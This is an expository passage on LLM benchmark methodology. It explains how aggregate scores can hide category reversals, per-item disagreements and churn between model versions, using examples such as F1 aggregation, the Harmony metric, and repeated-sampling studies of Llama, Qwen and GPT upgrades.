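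OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives a real example from SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly, got 75% wrong and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and declined 52%. Their accuracy over all questions is almost equal, but the older model makes nearly three times as many errors. The newer model is right on 46% of the questions it answers, and the older one on 24%. We would need a breakdown by category to tell whether these totals also hide a reversal, but publishing the shares of correct, wrong and declined answers is enough to show the difference in behaviour.

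### F1 and other scores that are not simple averages

The proof that a reversal cannot happen applies to weighted averages of category scores with fixed weights. Some common metrics are not computed this way, and they allow a reversal even when both models answer the same items.

*Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) examines metrics that divide one sum over items by another, Σ A_i / Σ B_i. For accuracy, B_i is always 1, so the metric is a simple average. For precision, B_i is 1 if the model flags item i and 0 otherwise, so the more items a model flags in a category, the more that category counts towards its overall precision. F1 has the same property, because it equals twice the number of correct flags divided by the sum of the number of flagged items and the number that deserve a flag. Recall instead weights each category by the number of items that deserve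 a flag, which is the same for both models.

Suppose two filters check 500 messages about finance and 500 about health, and each set contains 100 violations. In finance, both filters flag 100 messages. Filter A flags 90 of them correctly and Filter B 88, for F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.88. In health, A flags 300 messages and catches all 100 violations, for an F1 of 0.50. B flags only 40 messages, 33 of them correctly, for an F1 of 0.47. A leads in both categories, but B leads over all the messages, with an F1 of 0.71 to A's 0.63. A raises so many false alarms in health that the category makes up two-thirds of the denominator of its overall F1 (flags plus violations), compared with 41% for B. Averaging the two category scores with equal weights puts A ahead again, at 0.70 to 0.68.

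Some developers trained models to raise the average of an F1-like score computed on each item separately, hoping that this would also raise F1 over the whole dataset. Yuan and colleagues called the difference between these two quantities "Simpson's bias". On a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, they compared a small model before and after each of 115 training steps, and in 59 steps the two quantities moved in opposite directions. The versions being compared were nearly identical, so this is evidence only about close comparisons. The final models did not benefit from the approach either. Standard training gave a slightly higher F1 on the paraphrase test, 89.8 against 89.0, and a clearly higher one on recognising names in German text, 86.1 against 82.6.

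Combining categories can also shrink a model's lead without reversing it, if the lead is measured in odds. Suppose one model succeeds on 90% of the items in one category and 20% in another of equal size, and a second model succeeds on 80% and 10%. The first model's odds of success are 2.25 times the second's in each category. Overall, the success rates are 55% and 45%, and the first model's odds are only 1.49 times the second's. Arena ratings often use a log-odds scale, so their overall gaps can understate a consistent lead.

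### Two recent cases

Researchers sometimes use the name Simpson's paradox for any case in which a total hides a bad result. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three small models to show less gender bias and then measured how their behaviour changed on nine other attributes, such as age and disability. They used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Half the questions are ambiguous, and the right answer is that the text does not say. The other half include enough evidence to choose a person. These are the changes in accuracy on questions about physical appearance, in percentage points:

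| Model | Ambiguous questions | Questions with evidence | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −11.0 | +25.1 | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −14.3 | +20.3 | +3.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −2.4 | +8.8 | +3.2 |

Paraschou and colleagues relate this pattern to Simpson's paradox, but it is a cancellation, because the trained models got worse on one half of the questions and better on the other. A reversal would require a model to get worse in both halves but better overall on some attribute. That never happened, because accuracy on questions with evidence rose for every model and attribute. The pattern also doesn't meet the loosest definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which requires the overall change to lie outside the range of the changes in the groups.

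Overall accuracy rose for all 27 combinations of model and untargeted attribute, but accuracy on ambiguous questions fell for eight of them, in some cases only slightly. A drop on ambiguous questions means the model more often picks a person without evidence, which is the behaviour a bias test is meant to detect.

Mistral's accuracies before and after training also cover slightly different sets of questions, because the published figures leave out questions without a readable answer. Of the 1,576 questions on physical appearance, the model gave no readable answer to 105 before training and to only one afterwards. If these cases count as wrong, its drop on ambiguous questions is 7.6 points instead of 11.0. Llama and Qwen gave readable answers to every ambiguous question about physical appearance, so their declines are unaffected.

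The cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues contains a much larger mismatch. One task asks models to match 1,000 descriptions of software vulnerabilities to standard types of weakness, and the benchmark's own scoring program ignores unreadable answers. The same stored answers give opposite rankings of three models:

| Model | Correct among readable answers | Correct among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
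| Gemma-4 | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Primus-Nemotron | 71.7% | 9.1% |
| Foundation-Sec | 69.1% | 63.6% |

Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers, and both were correct. The rankings differ because the percentages have different denominators, not because Gemma-4 leads in every category of question. Neither column measures Gemma-4's knowledge of vulnerabilities well. The model scored 70.9% when Berriche and colleagues standardised the prompt, generation settings and scoring.

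Benchmarks in this field fairly often leave unreadable answers out of the denominator, as three of the eight did. In another benchmark's task of rating vulnerability severity, including those answers lowered the scores of nine of the ten models, by a median of 55.9 points.

### Which comparison to trust

When the category scores and the overall scores disagree, the right comparison depends on why the mixes differ. The computer scientist Judea Pearl proved that an action that makes success more likely in every group must also make it more likely overall, provided it does not change the sizes of the groups. The size of each kidney stone was set before a doctor chose the treatment, so it is correct to compare the treatments by stone size. The topic and difficulty of a test question are also set before a model sees it, so if two models received different mixes of topics, it is correct to compare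 them by category.

The overall comparison is the right one when the model determines which group a case falls into. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a medical example from Hesslow. Birth control pills can cause blood clots through a chemical in the blood, but they also prevent pregnancy, which causes clots too. Comparing women who take the pill with women who don't separately among pregnant and non-pregnant women would leave out this protective effect.

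A model's use of web search can produce the same reversal. Suppose Model A is right 85% of the time when it searches and 55% when it doesn't, while Model B is right 82% and 52% of the time. A is more accurate in both groups. But if A searches for 20% of the questions and B for 90%, A gets 61% right overall and B gets 79%. This can happen even when both models answer the same questions, because each model's decision to search determines which group a question falls into. Deciding when to search is part of B's skill, so the overall score is the fair comparison.

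Sorting answers by whether a program can read them raises the same problem. Gemma-4 beats Foundation-Sec among readable answers, both score zero among unreadable ones, and Gemma-4 scores much lower overall. That would count as a reversal under the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formal definition, which allows ties in some groups. But whether an answer is readable depends on the model, so leaving out the unreadable ones removes part of the performance a user would experience.

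Both situations can produce the same scores, so an evaluator has to know how the questions reached each model to tell which one applies. Assigning prompts to models at random gives each model nearly the same mix of categories in a large sample, which prevents reversals. If random assignment is impossible, the evaluator can reweight the categories to a common mix, as in the Berkeley example. However, reweighting corrects only for recorded categories. Users may send harder mathematics prompts to a strong model than to a weak one, and reweighting by subject would not correct for that difference.

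When a company replaces its model with one that is better in every category, users may also start giving the new model harder tasks, and its overall success rate could fall below the old one's. Comparing the success rates within each category then shows which model is more capable, but a manager planning for the number of failed requests needs the overall rate.

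## Evidence from re-analysing published answers

Some benchmark developers publish each model's answer to every question as well as its total score. Researchers can use these answers to compare the behaviour of two models with similar scores without running either model again.

### Different answers at similar accuracy

Yang and Wang compared models' published answers to two multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro (12,032 questions in 14 disciplines) and GPQA (448 expert-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry). For each pair of models, they calculated the share of questions on which the two gave different answers.

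| Pairs of models | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 16–76% | 17–70% |
| Pairs with comparable accuracy | 16–66% | 17–65% |
| Both models above 60% accuracy | 16–38% | 17–32% |

These ranges give the extremes, not the typical pair. Yang and Wang set no numerical limit on how far apart two "comparable" accuracies can be.

The highest figures probably come from weak models, because the measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and MMLU-Pro questions have up to nine wrong options. If two models each got 30% of ten-option questions right and their answers were otherwise unrelated, they would disagree on 86% of the questions. Only one model would be right on 42%, and the two would choose different wrong options on 44%. Two such models that disagreed on only 66% would agree more often than expected by chance.

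For strong models, the disagreement rate doesn't show how often only one of the two is correct. Take two models that each score 70%, and let x be the share of questions that only the first gets right. Because their scores are equal, x is also the share that only the second gets right. Both are wrong on 0.3 − x of the questions, so they can disagree on at most 2x + (0.3 − x), or 0.3 + x. If they disagree on 38%, x is at least 8%, and exactly one model is right on at least 16% of the questions. If they disagree on only 16%, x could be zero, which would mean they got the same questions right and differed only in their wrong answers. Yang and Wang's claim that comparable models get different questions right therefore holds at the top of the 16–38% range, but may not hold at the bottom.

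The 20–30% that Chang and colleagues observed in their investor-relations test is more direct evidence, because it counts only differences in correctness.

Yang and Wang argue that the disagreements cannot be random noise, because every model received fixed prompts and chose its words deterministically. That rules out chance in the choice of words, but an answer may still depend on the details of the test set-up. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) ran 12 models under 26 equally defensible configurations of a test. On average, 85% of the answers that earned a model credit became wrong under at least one other configuration. This is a worst case over many configurations, and any two would differ by much less. Even so, Yang and Wang don't report how often one model's answers change with the set-up, which is the natural baseline for disagreement between two models.

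### Equal accuracy and opposite errors

Yang and Wang also examined what happens when researchers use tied models to label data. In their simulation, a researcher has an AI annotator read the notes of 10,000 patients to test whether a new antibiotic causes an adverse event, such as a rash. The drug's true effect is a logistic regression coefficient of 1.0, so it multiplies the odds of the event by about 2.7.

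| Annotator | Errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| 2 | Misses 25% of events among treated patients and 1% among the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| 3 | Misses 3% of events among treated patients and 30% among the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

Annotators 2 and 3 are tied, but they misrepresent the drug's risk in opposite directions. In the simulation, about 50% of treated patients and 30% of untreated patients have the event. Annotator 2 records it in about 38% of treated patients and 30% of untreated patients, which makes the drug look much safer than it is. Annotator 3 records it in about 49% and 21%, which makes the drug look more dangerous than it is. The least accurate annotator comes closest to the drug's true effect because its errors are unrelated to treatment.

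Yang and Wang chose these error rates, so the simulation shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is. Annotator 2 is about 88% accurate on treated patients and almost perfect on untreated patients, so a researcher who checked its accuracy separately in each group would find the fault.

Yang and Wang then repeated two published studies, using eight language models in place of the original human coders. The first was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 children in 30 American elementary schools. The programme's estimated effect was 0.44 when trained raters scored the children's social studies essays, but ranged from 0.19 (Olmo-3-7B) to 0.35 (Gemma-3-27B) when the models scored them. All eight models' estimates were positive and statistically significant, but the largest was 84% above the smallest. A model's agreement with the human raters was a poor predictor of the effect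 it would show. Gpt-oss-120B's scores correlated most strongly with the human scores (0.73) but gave a modest effect, while Gemma's gave the largest effect with a correlation of 0.65.

The second study tested whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more often than it associates them with bad news. With labels from crowdworkers, the difference in probability was about 0.24. Labels from some of the models reproduced this finding, but those from Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B gave estimates with the opposite sign. Gpt-oss-120B's estimate was positive, and its labels differed from Gemma's on half of the news fragments.

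These two cases are good evidence that the choice of model can change a research finding. They are weaker evidence about models with equal scores, because Yang and Wang do not limit the comparison to models with the same accuracy. A model with 7 billion parameters and one with 27 billion may well differ in overall ability, which could explain some of the variation in the estimates. All eight models also gave a smaller effect than the human raters in the literacy trial, so comparing several models would not have revealed the full error.

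### How evenly a model's score is spread

*The Flaw of Averages* proposes a measure called Harmony, which describes how evenly a model performs across the parts of a benchmark. The calculation has four steps:

1. **Group the items.** Two questions count as similar if the model predicts similar words for both. A clustering algorithm uses these similarities to sort the benchmark into between 2 and 20 subdomains.
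2. **Score each subdomain.** Let a_i be the model's accuracy in subdomain i, w_i the subdomain's share of the items, and μ the overall accuracy, Σ w_i × a_i.
3. **Compare each subdomain with the overall score.** The closeness of subdomain i is K_i = exp(−((a_i − μ)/b)²). It is 1 if the subdomain's accuracy equals the overall accuracy, and it falls towards 0 as the two move apart. The bandwidth b sets how quickly it falls.
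4. **Measure the balance.** Each subdomain gets a share p_i = w_i × K_i / Σ w_j × K_j. Harmony is the entropy of these shares, −Σ p_i × log p_i, divided by log k, where k is the number of subdomains.

Harmony lies between 0 and 1, and is 1 when all subdomains are the same size and the model is equally accurate in each. A model that scores 90% in three of four equal subdomains and 50% in the fourth has a Harmony of 0.79.

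Harmony is less sensitive to the size of the gaps between subdomain scores than its description suggests. The bandwidth b is 1.4826 times the median distance of the subdomain scores from their own median, with a minimum of two points, so it grows as the scores spread out. With three equal subdomains, scores of 90, 80 and 70 and scores of 100, 80 and 60 both give a Harmony of 0.98. Harmony also doesn't show which subdomains are strong. If one model scores 90, 80 and 70 on the three subdomains and another scores 70, 80 and 90, they tie on both accuracy and Harmony. Because the grouping depends on each model's own predictions, the Harmony values of two models may be based on different subdomains.

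*The Flaw of Averages* calculated Harmony for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and found that performance was much more even across subdomains on some benchmarks than on others. For five Qwen3 models, average Harmony was 0.85 in MMLU college biology and 0.75 in MMLU college physics. In biology, a model with a higher overall score almost never trailed a weaker one in any subdomain. In physics, Qwen3-14B beat Qwen3-4B by 69.6% to 58.8% overall but trailed it in special relativity and electromagnetism. However, those subdomains have only 14 and 6 questions, and Qwen3-14B trailed by two questions in the first and one in the second.

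Harmony can also change while the overall score hardly moves. During the training of two OLMo 2 models, harmony dipped and then rose steadily, while average accuracy improved only slightly. Two checkpoints of the same model could therefore have almost the same leaderboard score even though the later one performed more evenly.

The detailed results include an exact tie. Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B both score 70.4% on the 135 questions of MMLU's anatomy test. Converting the published percentages into numbers of correct answers gives:

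| Subdomain | Questions | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General anatomy and physiology | 43 | 36 | 34 |
| Head and neck | 29 | 16 | 14 |
| Skeleton | 19 | 10 | 11 |
| Neurological disorders | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Developmental structures | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Three other subdomains | 21 | 18 | 18 |
| Total | 135 | 95 | 95 |

Each model is ahead by four questions in some subdomains and behind by four in others, so the differences cancel out. The gap in neurological disorders, 57% to 71%, is a difference of only two questions and could easily be chance. The same two models are also nearly tied on ARC-Easy, a school science test with 2,376 questions, at 87.2% and 87.5%, and their scores differ by at most 1.7 percentage points in any of its seven subdomains.

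### Shared errors, weak concepts and traits

*Task-Aware Evaluation and Error-Overlap Analysis for Large Language Models* (Madhyastha, 2025) measures how much two models' mistakes overlap by dividing the number of items both models fail by the number at least one fails. This ratio, the Jaccard similarity, is 100% if the models fail exactly the same items and 0% if they share no failures. For pairs of four strong models on Omni-MATH, a set of mathematics problems, it ranged from 54.5% to 62.5%.

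If two models each fail a fraction f of the items and their failures have overlap J, exactly one of them fails on a fraction 2f × (1 − J)/(1 + J) of the items. For example, if both fail 20% of the items with an overlap of 60%, exactly one model fails on 10% of the items. Independent errors would give an overlap of 11%, so these models share far more of their mistakes than chance would produce.

The same overlap can mean something different for weaker models, so it is hard to interpret without both models' failure rates. On GPQA, Madhyastha found overlaps of 57–62% among four OLMo models, almost the same range as for the strong models in mathematics. But the OLMo models answered only 23–38% of all the multiple-choice questions in the analysis correctly. Two models that each fail 70% of a test will have an overlap of 54% even if their errors are independent.

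Other methods look for patterns that no one has labelled in advance. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features. An automatic procedure gives each feature a short description, such as "Historical date and time period formatting". The model's score on a concept is its average score over the test items, weighted by how strongly each item activates that feature:

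Σ m_i × s_i / Σ s_i,

where m_i is the model's score on item i and s_i is the activation.

On ten benchmarks, the weakest concepts for Llama 3.1 8B included politely rejecting inappropriate requests and maintaining professional boundaries. Its strongest included programming loops and expressing a commitment to help. The model did poorly on items that activated the refusal feature, but this doesn't establish that it is bad at refusing, because those items may have been harder. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The method also profiles one model at a time, so someone comparing two tied models would still have to check whether their concept scores differ by more than noise.

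*Probing Memes in LLMs* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares tied models more directly. It first describes each question by how a population of models responded to it. For example, a question's difficulty is the share of models that fail it, and its risk is high if models that fail it also tend to fail many others. The paper then scores each model on several traits by giving more weight to questions with particular properties. The "Difficulty" score emphasises hard questions, and the "Caution" score emphasises questions that are easy and typical but high-risk.

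GPT-5 nano and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had nearly the same average accuracy over three tests of mathematics and knowledge, at 66.8% and 66.1%. GPT-5 nano was better at hard questions, scoring 51.4 on Difficulty to Claude's 43.7, while Claude was more dependable on easy ones, scoring 80.8 on Caution to GPT-5 nano's 71.8.

Peng and colleagues calculated many scores for many models, so some contrasts like this one would arise by chance. However, their separate experiment suggests that the traits are at least partly real. They chose two models with similar accuracy but different Difficulty scores, then assigned each new mathematics problem to one of them based on its difficulty label. This raised accuracy by up to 3.15 percentage points over the baselines, which would not have happened if the two models had been interchangeable.

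### How much a single number captures

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Correlations were fairly high even between different kinds of benchmark, such as mathematics and coding. Epoch's summary gives a median of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them, but its description of the analysis reverses these figures.

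Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for the most variation between models. The first component captured about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it resembles an ordinary average. This supports using a single score when a buyer does not yet know what tasks the model will do.

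The correlations also explain why one number cannot describe two tied models completely. Suppose a model's score on each benchmark is the sum of a general level g and an independent part e that is specific to that benchmark. The correlation between two benchmarks is then

ρ = Var(g) / (Var(g) + Var(e)).

If two models have the same g, their gap on a given benchmark comes entirely from e. The standard deviation of that gap is √(2(1 − ρ)) × σ, where σ is the standard deviation of scores on that benchmark across all models. With ρ at 0.73 and σ at 20 points, this is about 15 points, compared with 28 points for two models chosen at random. Having the same general level therefore roughly halves the gap to expect on any one benchmark, but a gap of 15 points would still be unremarkable. Even if ρ were 0.90, the standard deviation would be 9 points.

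This calculation is rough because Epoch's figure is a correlation of ranks, and e includes measurement error as well as real strengths and weaknesses. That error may be considerable. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and concluded that aggregate scores contain substantial measurement noise.

Correlations also rise when a comparison includes models of very different ages. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which can produce a high correlation even on benchmarks where current models diverge. One of the benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. In the example above, g has a standard deviation of about 17 points and e about 10. If a buyer considered only recent models whose general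 levels had a standard deviation of 5 points, the correlation would drop from 0.73 to 0.19, but the gaps between tied models would be as large as before.

Epoch found signs of a second component, which it named "Claudiness". Models with high values tend to do well on agentic tasks, such as operating a computer or doing simulated office work, and poorly on visual tasks and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. Those with the lowest were OpenAI models, including GPT-5 and several versions of GPT-4o. Two models could therefore have the same general capability even though one is better at agentic tasks and the other at very hard mathematics.

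The evidence for this component is modest. The component was only slightly larger than those Epoch obtained from random data, and Epoch had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models. Epoch still considers it plausible because it fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents. User votes in *Who Defines "Best"?* offer some independent support. Claude models stood out in data processing and analysis, the category whose ranking had the lowest correlation with the overall ranking.

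Researchers disagree on how many dimensions such data contain. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two 2023 studies, one that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and one that found a single general factor. It attributes the conflict partly to the choice of tests and models. For example, a collection with few agent tasks would be unlikely to reveal a dimension that separates models that are good at agent tasks from models that are good at mathematics.

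### Counting the ties that hide a difference

None of these studies reports what share of tied models have sharply different category profiles. There appears to be no published count, though a little-noticed paper may contain one. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* comes closest but reports only a median category gap.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) does count tied pairs, using reliability instead of category scores. It found 164 pairs of models with accuracy within three points of each other on one of five benchmarks. For each pair, it compared the share of questions that each model consistently gets right, called the reliable share. The two shares differed by at least five points in 37% of the pairs, and the difference was statistically significant in 54%. In 24% of the pairs, the more accurate model had the smaller reliable share.

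The same analysis found that reliable shares differed by more than accuracies in 87% of the pairs. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the pairs were chosen for their close accuracies, with a median gap of 1.4 points, so almost any other measure would tend to show a larger gap. The 37% figure is more informative because it counts the pairs beyond a fixed threshold. However, it does not measure how often category profiles differ, since one model could be less consistent than another by the same amount in every subject.

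A count by category would cover many pairs of models, because leading models often have very similar scores. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) found that the top models, up to ten per benchmark, scored within three standard errors of each other on six of the benchmarks it examined. The scores of ten equally able models would also be expected to span about three standard errors.

MMLU-Pro already provides the data for such a count, with published answers and an average of about 860 questions per discipline. For two models that score around 70%, the gap in an average-sized discipline would have a 95% margin of error of about four points, and comparing the models question by question would reduce it. A researcher could select every pair whose overall scores are statistically indistinguishable, test whether the gap between the models varies across the 14 disciplines, and report the share of pairs in which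 it does. Repeating the test with a second prompt would show how many of those differences depend on the set-up.

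## Evidence from asking the same questions many times

If one model answers a question correctly and another gets it wrong, the first may be better at that question, or the difference may be due to chance. Asking both models the same question many times can show which is true. Two studies from 2026 did this for successive versions of the same model, which often have nearly equal overall scores.

### Why one answer is not enough

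Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, assume that a model has a separate probability p of answering each item correctly and that its answers are independent draws. They estimate p as the share of correct answers in k attempts. Suppose p for an item is 0.5 before and after an update. If a tester collects one answer from each version, the result will go from right to wrong a quarter of the time and from wrong to right another quarter, even though the update did not change p.

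With n items, the variance of the overall score is

(μ − μ² − σ²)/(nk) + σ²/n,

where μ is the mean of p over the items and σ² is its variance between items. The first term is the noise from re-answering, and the second comes from the choice of items.

The quantity μ − μ² − σ² is also the average of p(1 − p). Doubling it gives the share of items on which two runs of the same model will differ in correctness. Zhang and colleagues asked four open models each question 50 times. Their MMLU-Pro results imply that this share is about 13% for Llama 3.1 8B and 19% for Qwen 2.5 7B. A developer who replaced Qwen with an identical copy could therefore see 9% of the items go from right to wrong.

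This noise almost entirely averages out in the total score. Over 12,187 questions, Qwen's best and worst single runs were 1.3 points apart, about what the formula predicts. Llama's were 10 points apart, roughly ten times the prediction, so something besides the random choice of words probably differed between its runs.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* compares more than 100,000 pairs of models, with both models in each pair answering the same questions. In these comparisons, variation in a model's answers when it is asked the same question again usually adds more noise to the gap between the two models' scores than the choice of questions does.

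A tester can remove the randomness by making the model always choose the most likely next word, which is called greedy decoding. The answer is then repeatable, but it doesn't show how close the model came to giving a different one. Greedy decoding can also misrepresent how the model performs in normal use. On MuSR, a reasoning test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.8% with greedy decoding and averaged 29.0% over 50 randomly sampled answers per question.

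Identifying which items changed between two versions takes many answers to each item. For an item with p near 0.5, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the versions is about ±80 percentage points with three answers from each version, ±44 with ten and ±20 with 50.

### Negative flips

Research on this problem began with image classifiers, which normally give the same image the same label every time. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) studied "negative flips", items that an old model gets right and its replacement gets wrong. It compared two networks with the same design and training data but different random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they differed on 10.4% of the images. Retraining a model can therefore change which errors it makes without changing its accuracy, even if the developer changes nothing on purpose.

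In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) found negative flips across the tasks of GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides the negative flip rate by the new model's error rate to get the share of the new model's errors that the old model did not make.

Negative flips, items that the older model answered correctly and the newer one got wrong, can be common even when the overall scores are nearly equal. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 1 and Llama 2 for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. Llama 2 scored 72.91% and Llama 1 scored 72.74%, but 10.27% of the items were negative flips, which made up 38% of Llama 2's errors. They saw more negative flips when an update changed the overall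 score less. This is partly because a much more accurate new model makes fewer errors of any kind.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted flips in newer models, using one greedy answer per item. On 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions, the update from Llama 3 to 3.1 lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, but the new version missed 277 of the 951 questions that the old one had answered correctly. Qwen 3 scored 2.1 points higher than Qwen 2.5 but missed 365 of the 1,245 questions that Qwen 2.5 had answered correctly. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Mistral 7B v0.3 scored 1.8 points higher than v0.2 but missed 248 of the 449 problems that v0.2 had solved.

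These counts cannot distinguish an item whose p fell from 0.9 to 0.1 from one whose p fell from 0.51 to 0.49.

### Ten answers per question

Cacioli tested the same Llama and Qwen upgrades with repeated sampling. Each of the four models answered 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times, with 500 each in physics, law, psychology and economics.

To decide which items had changed, Cacioli adapted the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology. Jacobson and Truax described it in 1991 as a way to judge whether a therapy patient's score has changed by more than measurement error. For each item, the index is

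RCI = (p_new − p_old) / S_diff,

where p_new and p_old are the shares of correct answers from the two versions. The denominator combines the measurement error of both:

S_diff = √(SEM_old² + SEM_new²), with SEM = SD × √(1 − r).

SD is the spread of the shares across items. The reliability r measures how well the shares from half of the ten answers agree with those from the other half. An item has reliably improved if its index is above 1.96 and reliably deteriorated if its index is below −1.96. Churn is the share of items that changed reliably in either direction.

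| Upgrade | Overall change | Improved | Deteriorated | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | +1.6 points | 11.0% | 10.3% | 21.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.8 points | 15.3% | 12.7% | 28.0% |

Despite the gains, performance also fell in some subjects. Llama 3.1 did better in economics, law and psychology, but in physics only 66 items improved for every 100 that got worse. Qwen 3 did better in every subject except law, where 80 items improved for every 100 that got worse.

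Cacioli then compared the index with greedy answers for the Llama upgrade. Of the 425 items that had reliably changed, 179 (42%) showed no change in the greedy answers. Of the 329 items whose greedy answers flipped, 83 (25%) had not reliably changed.

However, the index can count chance variation as reliable change for some items. S_diff is 0.085 for Llama and 0.055 for Qwen, so a change of two answers in ten counts as reliable for both. This threshold makes sense for items that a model almost always gets right or wrong, which are the majority and keep S_diff low. But if an item's true p is 0.5 for both versions, two sets of ten answers will differ by at least two correct answers about half the time. Cacioli acknowledges the problem of using one error estimate for all items, but calls the analysis conservative because a version with separate estimates by difficulty found more change.

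The larger changes are more convincing evidence of real differences between versions. The share of correct answers changed by at least four in ten on about 300 Llama items and 470 Qwen items. Excluding items that both versions always got right or always got wrong leaves 952 Llama items and 652 Qwen items that could show a change. If none of these had really changed, chance would produce changes that large on at most about 110 Llama items and 75 Qwen items. Overall gains were below three points, so many of the real changes must have cancelled out.

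Cacioli also built a permutation null by shuffling the version labels many times and repeating the classification after each shuffle. This estimates the counts to expect if the labels made no difference. For Qwen, the null's 95th percentile was 299 items in each direction. The 306 improvements exceeded it, but the 254 deteriorations did not.

The null probably did not test whether the deteriorations were noise. Cacioli describes "block-level" permutations, and the published thresholds match a procedure that swaps an item's whole set of ten answers between versions. This reverses the direction of a change but not its size. With 560 changed items, each direction would get 280 on average and rarely more than 299, so improvements and deteriorations could never both exceed the threshold. Qwen's result therefore indicates that improvements outnumbered deteriorations by more than chance, but not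 how many of either were real.

The Llama counts have a different problem. Cacioli compares 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations with a threshold of 229, and both exceed it. But 11.0% and 10.3% of 2,000 items are only about 220 and 206, both below the threshold.

Regression toward the mean explains part of the churn. Among 454 Llama items with an old success rate of 0–20%, 163 improved and none deteriorated. Among 187 items at 80–100%, 105 deteriorated and none improved. An item the old version never got right cannot get worse, and one it got right by luck will tend to look worse next time.

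Cacioli argues that regression toward the middle cannot account for the subject reversals, because it would affect the same subjects in both model families. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since the two older models may have started from different levels in each subject. The items that changed for Llama were also almost unrelated to those that changed for Qwen (a correlation of 0.11), which suggests that the changes were specific to each model and not due to a set of unstable questions.

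### Fifty answers per question

*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) used a stricter test on larger commercial models. It compared the three possible upgrades among OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model answered each of the 900 items 50 times: 500 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, 100 hard problems from Omni-MATH, and the 300 prompts of IFBench, a test of following instructions. Only the model name changed between requests.

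For each upgrade and benchmark, the analysis had four steps:

1. Fisher's exact test gives each item a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both versions had the same chance of success. For 45 correct answers out of 50 against 30 out of 50, it is about 0.001.
2. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the p-values of all m items from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × rank/m. That item and all those ranked before it are significant. On average, at most 5% of the items selected this way will be false alarms.
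3. A significant item counts as reliably changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 points.
4. A permutation null pools the 100 answers to each item, deals them at random into two sets of 50, and repeats the first three steps. Xu and Wu did this 1,000 times.

This null mixes individual answers, so it does test for noise. It produced no reliable changes at the 95th percentile in any of the nine combinations of upgrade and benchmark. The real data contained 457 reliable changes, and every combination had both improvements and regressions. The table shows the four combinations with the smallest overall changes.

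| Upgrade | Benchmark | Overall change | Improved | Regressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −2.0 points | 10.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |

Xu and Wu don't report margins of error for the overall changes. If the reliably changed items moved by about 50 points on average, the margins would be roughly ±1.5 points on SuperGPQA and ±2.5 or slightly more on IFBench. The first three rows would then be ties, but not the fourth.

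A few of the 457 changes are probably false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is strictest under the null, where no item changed. When many items really have changed, it allows up to 5% of the selected items to be wrong, or about 23 here. The 20-point minimum made little difference on SuperGPQA. With a 10-point minimum, the churn from GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol would have been 12.4% instead of 12.0%.

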